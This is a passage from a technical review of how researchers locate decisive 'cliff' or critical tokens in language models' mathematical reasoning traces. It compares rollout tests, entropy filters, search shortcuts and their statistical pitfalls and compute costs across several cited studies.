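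The correction is designed to prevent even one false alarm. A researcher who can tolerate a few false alarms among many real findings could use a less strict test and fewer rollouts.

### Why check with fresh rollouts?

Searching in two stages usually takes fewer rollouts. The researcher first screens every position with a moderate number of rollouts, then draws a new, larger sample before and after each token that passes. The results from the new sample need correcting only for the number of tokens that passed, which may be ten instead of 1,000. Confirming a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 at ten positions takes about 580 rollouts before and 580 after each token, or 11,600. With the 64,000 used for screening, the search takes about 75,600 rollouts, compared with 1.1 million to test all 1,000 positions for a fall of that size.

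The second sample must be new because the screening selects some tokens whose measured success rate fell partly by chance. If a trace has a constant success probability of 0.5, the tokens that pass Ko and colleagues' rule by chance will show an average fall of about 27 points. Reusing the same rollouts in the second sample would keep some of that error, while fresh rollouts would show an average fall of zero. Estimates of real falls also shrink with fresh rollouts, though by less, because a token is more likely to pass if noise exaggerated its effect.

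Ko and colleagues drew fresh rollouts around the first cliff tokens in both correct and wrong traces. Each token had originally shown a fall of at least 18 points. In the new rollouts, the average fall, weighted by the number of traces, was about 23 points in wrong traces and 11 points in correct ones. The table shows a few of the groups, all on MATH-500 problems.

| Model | Traces | Number | Success just before | Success just after |
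|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong | 27 | 54% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Wrong | 14 | 48% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct | 13 | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Correct | 10 | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 9 | 62% | 61% |

The effect clearly persists for Llama-3.1-8B but almost disappears in the correct Qwen3 traces. This suggests that many of the cliff tokens in those Qwen3 traces were false alarms or had much smaller effects than they first appeared to. The groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen3-4B fall runs from −8 to 12 points, so some of that model's nine tokens may still be real cliff tokens.

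Fresh rollouts can remove false alarms, but they can't recover changes that the first screen missed. With 64 rollouts and Ko and colleagues' rule, only about 5% of true 10-point falls would pass that screen. To find changes that small, a researcher needs either a looser first screen, which leaves more false candidates to check, or a way to combine evidence from neighboring positions.

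## Do the tokens that rollouts flag have high entropy?

The tokens that rollouts flag tend to have higher entropy than ordinary ones. Ko and colleagues looked up the entropy at each of their 709 cliff tokens. Depending on the model, 51% to 91% of the cliff tokens were at positions where the model had some real uncertainty about the next token, compared with 22% to 36% of all tokens. But very few uncertain tokens are cliff tokens, and the cliff tokens at near-certain positions are probably false alarms.

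### Critical tokens by type

An earlier study by Lin and colleagues (November 2024; ICML 2025) offers only indirect evidence, because they sorted critical tokens by type and not by entropy. The tokens came from 200 wrong solutions written by a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters.

| Type of critical token | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 32 | 25 |
| Operator, such as "+" | 13 | 31 |
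| Function word | 18 | 23 |
| Content word | 22 | 16 |
| Punctuation | 15 | 5 |

Numbers and operators are 45 of the critical tokens in one set and 56 in the other. Wang and colleagues found that parts of mathematical expressions have some of the lowest average entropies, so a search for words with high average entropy would miss many critical tokens. But a digit can be much more uncertain at one position than at another. Mathematics solutions also contain many numbers, so we can't tell whether numbers are more likely than other tokens to be critical without knowing how common each type is overall.

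The recovery test allows a rough estimate of how probable the critical tokens were. When Lin and colleagues barred the critical token and made the model write something else, about 30% of single attempts succeeded. Ko and colleagues let a similar model continue freely from just before its critical tokens on grade-school problems, and 11.5% of attempts succeeded. Almost no attempt succeeds if the model writes the critical token again, so the free attempts succeed only when it writes something else:

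0.115 ≈ (1 − p) × 0.30

This gives p ≈ 0.6, where p is the probability of the critical token. If a token has that probability, the entropy at its position is at least 0.67 nats, about the cutoff for Wang and colleagues' top fifth. But the estimate combines two versions of Llama and two sets of problems, and an average of 0.6 could come from mixing near-certain tokens with improbable ones.

Many critical tokens came before or after the error that people had marked. On grade-school problems, 33 came before it and 32 after. On competition problems, 56 came before and 31 after. When the critical token came later, the model could still recover after making its mistake. Calculation errors matched best, with 26 of 60 critical tokens falling on the marked error in the grade-school set. None of the 17 misunderstandings in the competition set matched.

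With 64 attempts instead of one, barring the critical token led to at least one success in over 90% of cases. This doesn't require a high success rate per attempt, since even a 5% chance would produce at least one success in 64 attempts 96% of the time.

### Deleting a cliff token

Ko and colleagues used 230 problems: 100 at grade-school level, 100 from MATH-500 and the 30 from AIME 2025. They had each of seven models write one solution per problem and kept every solution, correct or not.

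They deleted the first cliff token in a wrong trace and let the model continue. Unlike Lin and colleagues, they didn't bar the token, so the model could write it again. Deletion still raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on grade-school problems by 37 points. Qwen3-4B's success rate on the same problems barely changed, from 36% to 38%, but only four of its traces qualified, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to 13 points.

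In every wrong trace with a cliff token, at least one of the 64 attempts succeeded after the researchers deleted the token. The definition of a cliff token nearly guarantees this, because a token qualifies only if the estimated success probability before it is at least 18%, and at 18% the chance of 64 failures in a row is about three in a million. The results with the token kept are more informative. All 64 attempts failed in about 14% of cases on average, so some cliff tokens are very hard to recover from.

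### Where cliff tokens occur

To classify the cliff tokens, Ko and colleagues used an entropy cutoff of 0.056 nats, the entropy of a 99/1 split between two tokens. Below this cutoff, the most probable token always has a probability above 99%. They defined three types:

- A deterministic cliff is the model's top choice at a position below the cutoff.
- An uncertain cliff is the model's top choice at a position above the cutoff.
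- A sampled-off cliff is any other token at a position above the cutoff.

Six cliff tokens fit none of these definitions because they were improbable tokens at low-entropy positions. The table gives the share of cliff tokens that fit each definition, then the share of all tokens that fit it.

| Model | Deterministic: cliffs / all tokens | Uncertain: cliffs / all tokens | Sampled-off: cliffs / all tokens |
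|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% / 69.1% | 34.4% / 27.8% | 17.7% / 3.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% / 73.9% | 36.1% / 23.6% | 19.4% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 32.2% | 28.2% / 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% / 66.8% | 25.2% / 28.3% | 52.8% / 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% / 73.5% | 25.3% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 4.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% / 74.3% | 28.8% / 22.0% | 62.2% / 3.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% / 77.6% | 29.8% / 19.7% | 21.4% / 2.7% |

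For Qwen3-8B, 52.1% of cliff tokens lie above the cutoff, compared with 30.9% of all tokens, so cliff tokens are about 1.7 times as likely to lie above it as tokens overall. The ratio is 2.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.6 for Llama-3.2-1B.

Most of this excess comes from sampled-off cliffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens other than the top choice make up 4.8% of the text but 52.8% of the cliff tokens, 11 times as much. Top choices above the cutoff are slightly less common among cliff tokens than in the text as a whole, while in the other models they are 1.1 to 1.5 times as common. An unlikely token is therefore a much better clue to a cliff than the model's uncertainty. We would expect this from the 1 − p limit, since an improbable token has more room to change the success probability.

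Ko and colleagues also replaced the token at each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's top choice. The success probability rose in 15 cases, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in the other. So in most of these cases, random sampling had picked a worse token than the model's top choice.

The cutoff of 0.056 nats is low, since even a 98/2 split exceeds it. Ko and colleagues repeated the classification with other cutoffs, and their figures show what happens with a stricter filter:

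| Entropy cutoff (nats) | Qwen3-8B: cliffs above | Qwen3-8B: all tokens above | Llama-3.1-8B: cliffs above | Llama-3.1-8B: all tokens above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 53.1% | 38.1% | 81.9% | 47.9% |
| 0.056 | 52.1% | 30.9% | 78.0% | 33.1% |
| 0.199 | 46.9% | 24.7% | 74.8% | 25.5% |
| 0.325 | 43.7% | 21.6% | 72.4% | 22.1% |

With a threshold of 0.325 nats, the filter keeps roughly the top fifth of tokens by entropy, the same proportion that Wang and colleagues trained on. Among the kept tokens, cliff tokens are 2.0 times as common as expected by chance in Qwen3-8B and 3.3 times as common in Llama-3.1-8B.

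### Why most uncertain positions are false leads

Cliff tokens are so rare that a position two or three times as likely as average to hold one is still very unlikely to do so. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B writes 300 tokens per solution, and we flag every position with entropy above 0.056 nats.

- The model has 127 cliff tokens in 230 traces, or 0.55 per trace.
- Of these, 78% are above the cutoff, or 0.43 per trace.
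- The filter flags 33.1% of 300 tokens, or about 99 per trace.
- The share of flags that land on a cliff token is 0.43 / 99, or about 0.4%.

About one flagged token in 230 is a cliff token. The same calculation gives about one in 430 for Qwen3-8B. The fraction is lower for longer solutions unless the number of cliff tokens grows in proportion to length. Flagging only tokens that were not the model's top choice is more accurate, with about one flag in 50 correct for Llama-3.1-8B, but it misses nearly half of that model's cliff tokens.

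The cliff-token rule excludes rises and misses most falls of less than 20 points, so some decision tokens are not cliff tokens. But even if ten times as many decision tokens as cliff tokens were above the cutoff, more than 95% of the flags would still be wrong.

### Cliffs where the model was certain

Deterministic cliffs cannot, by definition, have the effect that Ko and colleagues measured, so their frequency doesn't show that entropy misses many important tokens. They make up 207 of the 709 cliff tokens overall, and 9% to 48% depending on the model.

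By the 1 − p limit, a token with a probability above 0.99 can't change the success probability by more than 0.01. The rule for a cliff token requires a measured fall of at least 0.18, so when it flags a token this probable, at least 0.17 of the fall must come from something other than the token.

The decoding settings tighten the limit further. Ko and colleagues used top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level and discards the rest. They set this level at 0.80 for the Qwen3 models, 0.90 for Llama and 0.95 for Gemma. A token with a probability above 0.99 passes any of these levels by itself, so the model always draws it. Every rollout from just before a deterministic cliff therefore begins with the cliff token. This means the rollouts from before and after the token have the same distribution, and the true fall is zero.

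Nor can we explain the falls as confident mistakes, because those leave the success probability low on both sides of the token.

### Noise or a technical fault?

Sampling noise could easily produce this many deterministic cliffs. Where the success probability is near 50%, noise alone passes Ko and colleagues' threshold about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, 207 false alarms would require an average of only about 40 near-certain tokens at such positions in each of the 1,610 traces.

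A technical fault is also possible. If researchers store a prefix as text and convert it back into tokens for each rollout, the text may split into different tokens, especially when the prefix ends in the middle of a word. The model then continues from tokens it didn't generate, and the 1 − p limit no longer applies. Ko and colleagues don't report how they handled this. They mention that batching and low-precision arithmetic can slightly change a model's output from run to run, but such small random differences are unlikely to cause falls of 18 points.

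Fresh rollouts help distinguish the two explanations. A fall caused by a fault in the prefix would recur in each new set of rollouts, but one caused by noise should disappear. Ko and colleagues didn't report the deletion tests separately for each type of cliff, but we can compare models that had many deterministic cliffs with models that had few.

If the true change at near-certain positions is zero, these positions can also serve as a control group, because every cliff token there is a false alarm. In Qwen3-8B, these deterministic cliffs make up 47.9% of all cliff tokens. Near-certain positions make up 69.1% of all tokens, so if noise affects all positions equally, about 69.1% of the false alarms should occur there. An estimated 47.9 / 69.1, or 69%, of the model's cliff tokens are then false alarms. The table gives this estimate for each model next to the average fall in fresh rollouts around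 the first cliff token, weighted by the number of traces.

| Model | Estimated false alarms among cliff tokens | Average fall in fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 8 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 10 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 13 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 15 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 26 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12% | 26 points |

The models with the most estimated false alarms have the smallest falls in fresh rollouts, as we would expect if the deterministic cliffs were noise. Across all seven models, we estimate that about 290 of the 709 cliff tokens, or 41%, are false alarms. We calculated this from published totals, assuming that middling success probabilities, where noise is greatest, are equally common at near-certain and uncertain positions. Running fresh rollouts at the 207 deterministic cliffs alone would be a much better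 test.

The paper's appendices don't address the problem. One shows that the overall pattern holds with other entropy cutoffs. But at the strictest cutoff, where the top choice has a probability above 99.9%, the 1 − p limit is ten times tighter, and deterministic cliffs still make up 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens.

In another appendix, Ko and colleagues tested whether two models of different sizes would write the same cliff token after the same prefix. Qwen3-0.6B chose the same token at 44 of Qwen3-8B's 46 deterministic cliffs, and Qwen3-8B did so at all 37 of Qwen3-0.6B's. They concluded that the models share a bias toward these failures. But related models would probably agree on almost any token to which one of them gives a 99% probability, such as the second half of a long word. The test doesn't compare cliff tokens with ordinary near-certain tokens or measure whether the token lowers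 the success probability.

Two of the paper's other conclusions also need caution. The share of deterministic cliffs grows with model size within both the Qwen3 and Llama families, which Ko and colleagues interpret as a shift from random errors to deterministic ones. The same trend would appear if larger models had fewer real cliffs, or if they spent more of each solution at intermediate success probabilities. Larger models also reached the correct answer more often after a cliff token (51.5% of affected traces for Qwen3-8B, 27.6% for Qwen3-0.6B). Better self-correction may explain part of this difference, but so may false alarms, since a trace with only a false alarm has no real cliff to recover from.

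Without the false alarms, the link between cliffs and entropy is stronger than it appears in the original table. For a model's most likely token to cause a true fall of 10 points, its probability can't be above 0.9, so the entropy must be at least 0.33 nats. A less likely token can cause such a fall at lower entropy, but the model rarely writes one when entropy is that low.

### Training on each type of cliff

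Ko and colleagues also tested whether the three types of cliff were equally useful for training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one piece of text over another. In their version, Cliff-DPO, each piece was a single token. They searched for cliff tokens in solutions to 7,473 grade-school problems, ran 64 rollouts for each of the ten most probable tokens at every cliff, and trained the model to prefer the tokens that did not cause a cliff.

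The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of grade-school problems and on MATH-500. Deterministic examples were much rarer than the other types, so Ko and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of each type.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Uncertain, equal size | Sampled-off, equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.1 | +2.2 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
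| Llama-3.2-1B | +1.2 | +3.0 | +5.0 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.9 | +4.1 | +4.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |

With all the data, deterministic cliffs were clearly the least useful. When the sets were the same size, their disadvantage shrank to about half a point for Llama-3.1-8B and one point for Qwen3-0.6B, and it disappeared for Llama-3.2-1B. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences in the amount of data.

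Ko and colleagues attribute the weak effect of deterministic cliffs to the models' confidence. The models gave these tokens an average probability of 99.9%, and training on them lowered it by no more than 0.06 percentage points. But the gains would also be small if the cliffs were false alarms, because there would be nothing useful to learn from them. We can't tell from the training results which explanation is right.

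### Starting from the uncertain tokens

Pang and colleagues instead selected uncertain tokens first and then tested them with rollouts. Their models had to decide whether two numbers in financial documents referred to the same fact. In each response, they took the five positions with the highest entropy, tried three alternative tokens at each and generated ten continuations per alternative. They counted a position as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative ended in a different answer from the original response.

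The share of positions that passed would directly measure how often high entropy marks a decision, but they don't report it. They do list the tokens that passed most often. With one training method, the list included "different", "not" and "annual", which concern the content of the question. With two others, the list included "but", "if" and "because", so some connectives passed too.

A token can pass this test without having any effect, because the researchers compared the continuations with a single original answer rather than with rollouts that kept the original token. Suppose 40% of continuations disagree with the original answer whatever token comes next. Each alternative token then has about a 17% chance of producing more than five disagreements in ten continuations, and a position with three alternatives has a 42% chance of passing.

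Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* that many connectives matter little. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one and identified the tokens on which the two still disagreed afterwards, including "So", "Wait", formatting marks and digits. These made up about 18% of a typical solution, but removing them in knock-out tests had a negligible effect on the small model's reasoning performance. The tests assessed kinds of token rather than individual occurrences, so an occasional "Wait" could still change the answer.

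### Scores against counterfactual labels

Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, tested a score that combines entropy with another signal. TIDE is a reinforcement learning method that gives more credit to some tokens than to others. For tokens in successful solutions, the score in its standard form is

s(x) = (1 − Σ √( p(v | x) · q(v | x) )) × H(x) / ln V

Here p and q are the next-token probabilities of the model being trained and of a fixed reference model, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The first factor is 0 when p and q are identical and 1 when they have no likely tokens in common. The second factor is the token entropy as a fraction of its maximum. A token scores highly only if the model is uncertain and differs from the reference.

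To check the score, Zhang and colleagues labeled "pivotal" tokens in 500 correct solutions totaling 412,000 tokens. A large language model marked steps such as substitutions and deductions. In a separate counterfactual test, they masked or resampled each token eight times and checked whether the outcome changed. They then measured how many of the top-scoring tenth of tokens were pivotal, and how often a random pivotal token scored higher than a random non-pivotal one.

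| Score | Pivotal tokens in the top tenth | Pivotal token scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 50% |
| Attention weights | 40% | 62% |
| Difference from the reference model | 55% | 68% |
| Difference × entropy | 72% | 80% |

Entropy improved the score, but the table has no row for entropy alone, so it can't show how well token entropy finds pivotal tokens by itself.

The labels also cover far more than decision tokens. They mark 15% of tokens as pivotal, or about 124 in an average solution of 824 tokens, while Ko and colleagues found fewer than one cliff token per trace. The counterfactual test may be one reason. Zhang and colleagues don't specify how many of the eight attempts had to fail for a token to count as pivotal. If one failure was enough, and each attempt had an 80% chance of success, a token with no effect would still be labeled pivotal 83% of the time. Zhang and colleagues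 acknowledge that the labels are approximate.

Some of the other numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that the combined score found 69% of the pivotal tokens. That is impossible if it refers to the top tenth, because a tenth of the tokens can include at most two thirds of a group that makes up 15% of them. The paper also gives the average entropy during training as 41% to 47% of the maximum, which would be more than 4 nats for any vocabulary of typical size. Papamichalis and Ruane measured averages below 0.6 nats when small models wrote their own solutions. The published entropies probably don't follow the stated formula, so this validation deserves little weight.

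Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the 5% of tokens with the highest scores, which lowered accuracy by 17.6 points. Disturbing a random 5% lowered it by 3.2 points. In an average solution, this changes about 41 tokens at once, so the result doesn't show that any one of them was decisive.

Their training experiments include a control that Wang and colleagues' work lacked, which is to weight tokens at random. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Math scored 36% with either equal or random weights. It scored 39% when the weights depended on entropy alone, 41% when training emphasized the top fifth of tokens by entropy, and 43% with the full TIDE score. The test has only 30 problems, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but the results suggest that entropy helps in training for some reason other than making the weights unequal.

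## What do rollout tests cost, and how can the cost be cut?

The cost of testing every token grows with the square of the trace's length. A trace that is twice as long has twice as many positions to test, and the average rollout is also twice as long. Ko and colleagues put this into a formula. If a trace has T tokens and a rollout from position t writes about T − t more, then N rollouts from every position generate

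N × T(T − 1) / 2 ≈ N × T² / 2 tokens

With 64 rollouts per position, testing a 1,000-token trace requires generating 32 million tokens, as much text as 32,000 complete solutions. A 10,000-token trace requires 3.2 billion. A substitution test multiplies these figures by the average number of candidates at each position. Computing entropy takes only one pass over the existing text.

### What researchers have paid

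| Study | Test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, original study | 30 rollouts per likely candidate | about 1 million tokens per trace |
| Lin and colleagues, grade-school problems | 64 rollouts per token | 0.58 million tokens per trace |
| Lin and colleagues, competition problems | 64 rollouts per token | 7.6 million tokens per trace |
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | 200 rollouts per likely candidate | 1.77 billion tokens for 100 questions and two models |
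| Ko and colleagues | 64 rollouts per token | 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 traces |

The formula fits these token totals well. For Bigelow and colleagues' original method, with a 200-token trace and 1.5 candidates per position, it gives 30 × 1.5 × 200² / 2, or 900,000 tokens. The two totals from Lin and colleagues correspond, under the formula, to solutions of about 135 and 490 tokens.

Ko and colleagues ran their rollouts on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), eight at a time. With all eight running continuously, the work would have taken three weeks. A trace took an average of 0.6 GPU-hours for grade-school problems, 3 for MATH-500 and 7.5 for AIME.

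They reduced the compute needed for AIME by limiting each rollout to 4,096 tokens, although the base traces could be twice as long. A rollout that reaches the limit without an answer can't count as a success. Rollouts from early positions have the most left to generate, so the limit lowers their measured success rate the most. The measured rate can then rise along the trace just because more rollouts finish within the limit, which would partly hide real drops in success rate.

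Ko and colleagues also stopped testing a trace after 20 positions in a row without a success. This misses almost no cliff tokens. If all 1,280 rollouts from those positions fail, the success probability is probably below 0.23%. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. A trace at 0.23% therefore has at most a 1.3% chance of ever returning to 18%, the lowest level at which a cliff token is possible. The saving is modest because rollouts from late positions are short, so stopping halfway through a trace saves only a quarter of the tokens.

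### Searching by halves

Abdin and colleagues found the training pairs for phi-4 with a method called Pivotal Token Search, which tests only a few positions per trace:

1. Estimate the success probability at the start and end of the trace.
2. If the two differ by less than a set gap, such as 0.2, discard the segment.
3. Otherwise, split the segment in the middle, estimate the success probability there and repeat the comparison for each half.
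4. If a segment has shrunk to a single token and still shows the gap, keep that token as pivotal.

If a 1,000-token trace contains one pivotal token and little else changes, the search finds it in about ten splits. With 64 rollouts per estimate, the search uses roughly 0.4 million tokens, compared with 32 million for testing every position. For a 10,000-token trace, it uses about 5 million instead of 3.2 billion. The search therefore saves the most on long traces, where testing every position is least practical.

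Abdin and colleagues searched only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy and very hard ones. Every solution to these questions also contains a change to trace, because the success probability must move by at least 0.2 to reach 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).

The search can miss pivotal tokens when rises and falls in the success probability cancel out. In the Qwen3-4B trace with two cliff tokens and a later recovery, a segment that began just before the first fall (at 69%) and ended after the recovery (at 80%) would show a net rise of only 11 percentage points. The search would discard that segment, along with both cliff tokens. Abdin and colleagues note that the method is certain to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves in nearly one direction throughout.

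Missing some tokens does little harm when collecting training data. The phi-4 developers assembled about 250,000 examples for this stage of training, which raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 77.6% to 80.4%. A missed token is a bigger problem for someone trying to explain a single trace.

### Sorting rollouts by their first token

The phi-4 developers also took the better and worse token for each training pair from rollouts they had already run. Each rollout started just before a position begins with a candidate token for that position, so grouping the rollouts by first token gives a small substitution test without running more rollouts.

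Sorting can also make a resampling test more precise. Let p be the probability of the token in the base trace. The shift that the token causes is 1 − p times the difference in success between rollouts that begin with it and rollouts that begin with something else. If success is near 50% in both groups, the standard error of the shift is

SE = √( 0.25 × (1 − p) / (p × N) )

With p = 0.9 and 64 rollouts, the error is about 2 points. Comparing 64 rollouts started before the token with 64 separate ones started after it gives an error of about 9 points and takes twice as many rollouts. The advantage disappears for improbable tokens. At p = 0.1, only about six of the 64 rollouts begin with the token and the error is 19 points, so testing such a token requires separate rollouts started after it.

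### Testing every few tokens

Another way to save compute is to test only every fourth or eighth token, which divides the compute by four or eight. To check what this would miss, Ko and colleagues divided their traces into chunks and flagged any chunk in which the success probability fell by more than their usual threshold from start to end.

| Chunk size | Cliff tokens caught | Flagged chunks that contain a cliff token |
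|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 40.7% | 60.2% |
| 8 tokens | 37.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 tokens | 35.9% | 62.1% |
| 32 tokens | 34.5% | 62.3% |

Even the smallest chunks missed most of the cliff tokens. Recoveries, where the success probability falls and rises again within the same chunk, are unlikely to be the main cause, though Ko and colleagues attribute the misses to them. A chunk of 32 tokens has far more room for a recovery than a chunk of four, yet it caught nearly as many cliff tokens.

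Noise in the original test is a better explanation. If about 41% of the cliff tokens are false alarms, as estimated earlier, most of those false alarms should disappear when the comparison uses estimates from other positions. Even a real fall of 20 points passes the threshold only 31% of the time. Running the token-by-token test again with fresh rollouts might therefore catch only a few more of the original cliff tokens than the four-token chunks did. Without that comparison, we can't use the chunks' 41% catch rate to work out how many cliff tokens are missed because of wider spacing.

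*Forking Fast* gives clearer results because its reference curves came from 200 rollouts per candidate. With 30 rollouts per candidate, the average error within ten tokens of a fork (measured as total variation distance) was 0.067 when Bigelow and colleagues tested every fourth token, 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. The error stayed near 0.16 with wider spacing, by which point the test was effectively missing the forks. Accuracy declined more slowly away from forks.

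### Pooling neighboring positions

If the outcome distribution hardly changes over a stretch of 50 tokens, the rollouts from all 50 positions measure nearly the same thing. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues used this redundancy to reduce the number of rollouts needed. Their method first looks for sudden breaks in the series of answer counts. Between breaks, it averages the counts from neighboring positions, weighting the nearest ones most. It never averages across a break, so it doesn't smooth out the forks it detects.

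The table shows how many times more rollouts the unsmoothed method would need for the same accuracy.

| Rollouts per candidate | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing helps most when there are few rollouts. But the figures for every token can't all be exact, because they imply that 30 smoothed rollouts are as accurate as 219 ordinary ones, while 100 smoothed rollouts are only as accurate as 160. The reference curves came from 200 rollouts, so comparisons at that level of accuracy are unreliable.

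Bigelow and colleagues cut the amount of sampling to about an eighth, with a small increase in error, by combining smoothing with wider spacing. They estimate that a cut to about a quarter would keep the forks as accurate as before.

Smoothing stops helping near the largest forks, which matter most. It improved the estimates near forks where the outcome distribution moved by at least 0.10. At a threshold of 0.15 the advantage disappeared, and at 0.20 the smoothed curves were slightly worse than the raw ones. If the method misses a break or misplaces it by a few tokens, it mixes answers from both sides of the fork. In one DeepSeek trace, the error was 0.009 with break detection and 0.272 without it.

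The error bars on the smoothed curves are also misleading. On the questions used to develop the method, the 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, and Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them. Smoothing can show where to look for a fork, but confirming its size requires ordinary rollouts.

### One or two greedy continuations

In October 2025, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, cut the number of rollouts per position from dozens to two. They began with solutions that a model had written correctly by greedy decoding. At each position they forced in the model's second choice and then its third, and let the model finish greedily both times. If both continuations reached a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. (Lin and colleagues' critical tokens, by contrast,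 are in wrong solutions.)

Two continuations per position would take about 1 million tokens for a 1,000-token solution. Ruan and colleagues also ran the continuations from all positions in parallel, which saves time but not tokens. On eight A100s, this cut the time to label 1,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3 hours to half an hour, or about 4 GPU-hours. Testing 1,000 grade-school traces would take roughly 560 GPU-hours at Ko and colleagues' average GPU time per trace.

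Each greedy continuation shows only whether one attempt succeeds, not how often a token leads to success. Suppose the original token leads to success 95% of the time and an alternative 60% of the time. The greedy continuation from the alternative may well be correct, and the test would then label the original token replaceable despite the 35-point difference. Two tokens with success rates of 52% and 48% can also give opposite results. The test also can't locate the failure in a wrong solution, because it starts only from correct ones.

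The test also doesn't account for how likely the model was to write the alternatives. Even if a digit has a probability of 99.9%, the test replaces it with the second choice, which usually ruins the calculation. This probably explains why Ruan and colleagues labeled 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens critical, or about 17 tokens in a typical Qwen2.5-7B solution. More than 80% of that model's critical tokens were numbers, and their average entropy was no higher than that of other tokens (0.196 against 0.211). Many of them are necessary for the answer but aren't decisions that the model could easily have made differently.

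These labels were still useful for training. Ruan and colleagues trained five models on only the critical tokens, and separate copies on the same number of high-entropy tokens. Training on the critical tokens gave every model higher average accuracy on eleven mathematics tests, for example 59.2% against 55.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. When the labels came from testing only the second choice, which took half the compute, accuracy was 58.7%. The comparison doesn't include a random selection of tokens. Training Qwen2.5-7B on numbers alone also achieved part of the gain, so some of the benefit may come from the focus on digits.

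### Scores that need no rollouts for each token

Lin and colleagues replaced rollouts with a comparison between two models, a method they call contrastive estimation. They trained one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones. Each token in a wrong solution then receives a score s:

ln s = (1 + β) ln p⁺ − β ln p⁻ − ln Z

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the token's probabilities under the models trained on correct and incorrect solutions, β is a weight set to 1, and Z makes the scores over the vocabulary add up to one. A low score means the token is more typical of wrong solutions than of right ones.

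Lin and colleagues report that contrastive estimation takes as little as 0.002% of the computation of rollouts, but their calculation compares different units. It counts one forward pass per generated token for rollouts, but only one per whole solution when the two models train or assign scores. Those solutions are about 135 tokens long, so the share is about 0.3% when measured in tokens processed. The calculation also leaves out the 64 solutions per problem that they sampled to get training data. Even with those included, contrastive estimation takes just under 2% of the computation of rollouts.

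The scores measure how closely tokens are associated with wrong solutions, which doesn't establish that those tokens caused the failure. Tokens that come after a mistake may also be typical of wrong solutions. Lin and colleagues tested the scores by giving more weight to low-scoring tokens in training, which raised average accuracy on grade-school problems to 77.2%, compared with 75.4% for the best rival method. This result shows that the scores are useful for training, but not that they locate the token where a particular trace failed.

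Another shortcut is to reword the question. In *Finding the Cracks*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed paraphrases of a question in front of a finished solution and marked the positions where the model's top-ranked token no longer matched the written one. This takes one pass per paraphrase. In 100 wrong solutions to grade-school problems, replacing the marked tokens improved accuracy more than replacing random ones. But the method finds tokens that depend on the question's wording, and these can include near-ties such as "So" and "Thus". Shi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the position where the new top-ranked token is furthest ahead of the written one.

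Predictions from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, may also replace some rollouts. Zur and colleagues found in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* that hidden states can predict the outcome distribution. Yang and colleagues' predictor, which chose between candidate tokens, used similar internal activity.

A trained predictor takes little compute to run and can be used while the model is still generating, when there is no time for thousands of rollouts. But it needs rollouts as training data, and it may not work on another model or kind of problem. To detect a decision token, it must also accurately predict the difference between neighboring positions. A predictor that is typically wrong by ten points can suggest where to run rollouts but can't confirm a ten-point fall.

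### When is entropy a safe first filter?

Some methods use entropy to choose a few positions and then run a more expensive test only there. Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, gives each position a score that adds three quantities:

- the token entropy
- one minus the gap between the two highest token probabilities
- half the difference between the model's average predictions in the five tokens before and the five tokens after

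The last two can add at most 1.5 in total, while entropy can reach several nats, so it has the most influence at very uncertain positions. Chang selects the eight highest-scoring positions in a trace. At each one, the method blocks the model's access to one earlier piece of text at a time and measures how the next-token probabilities change. This takes about 12 seconds per trace for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, because the model never writes a new continuation.

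The interventions had larger effects at the selected positions than at random ones. But probabilities are easier to shift where the model is uncertain, whether or not the choice affects the answer. The method is designed to show which earlier text influenced an uncertain choice, but it doesn't test whether that choice changed the answer.

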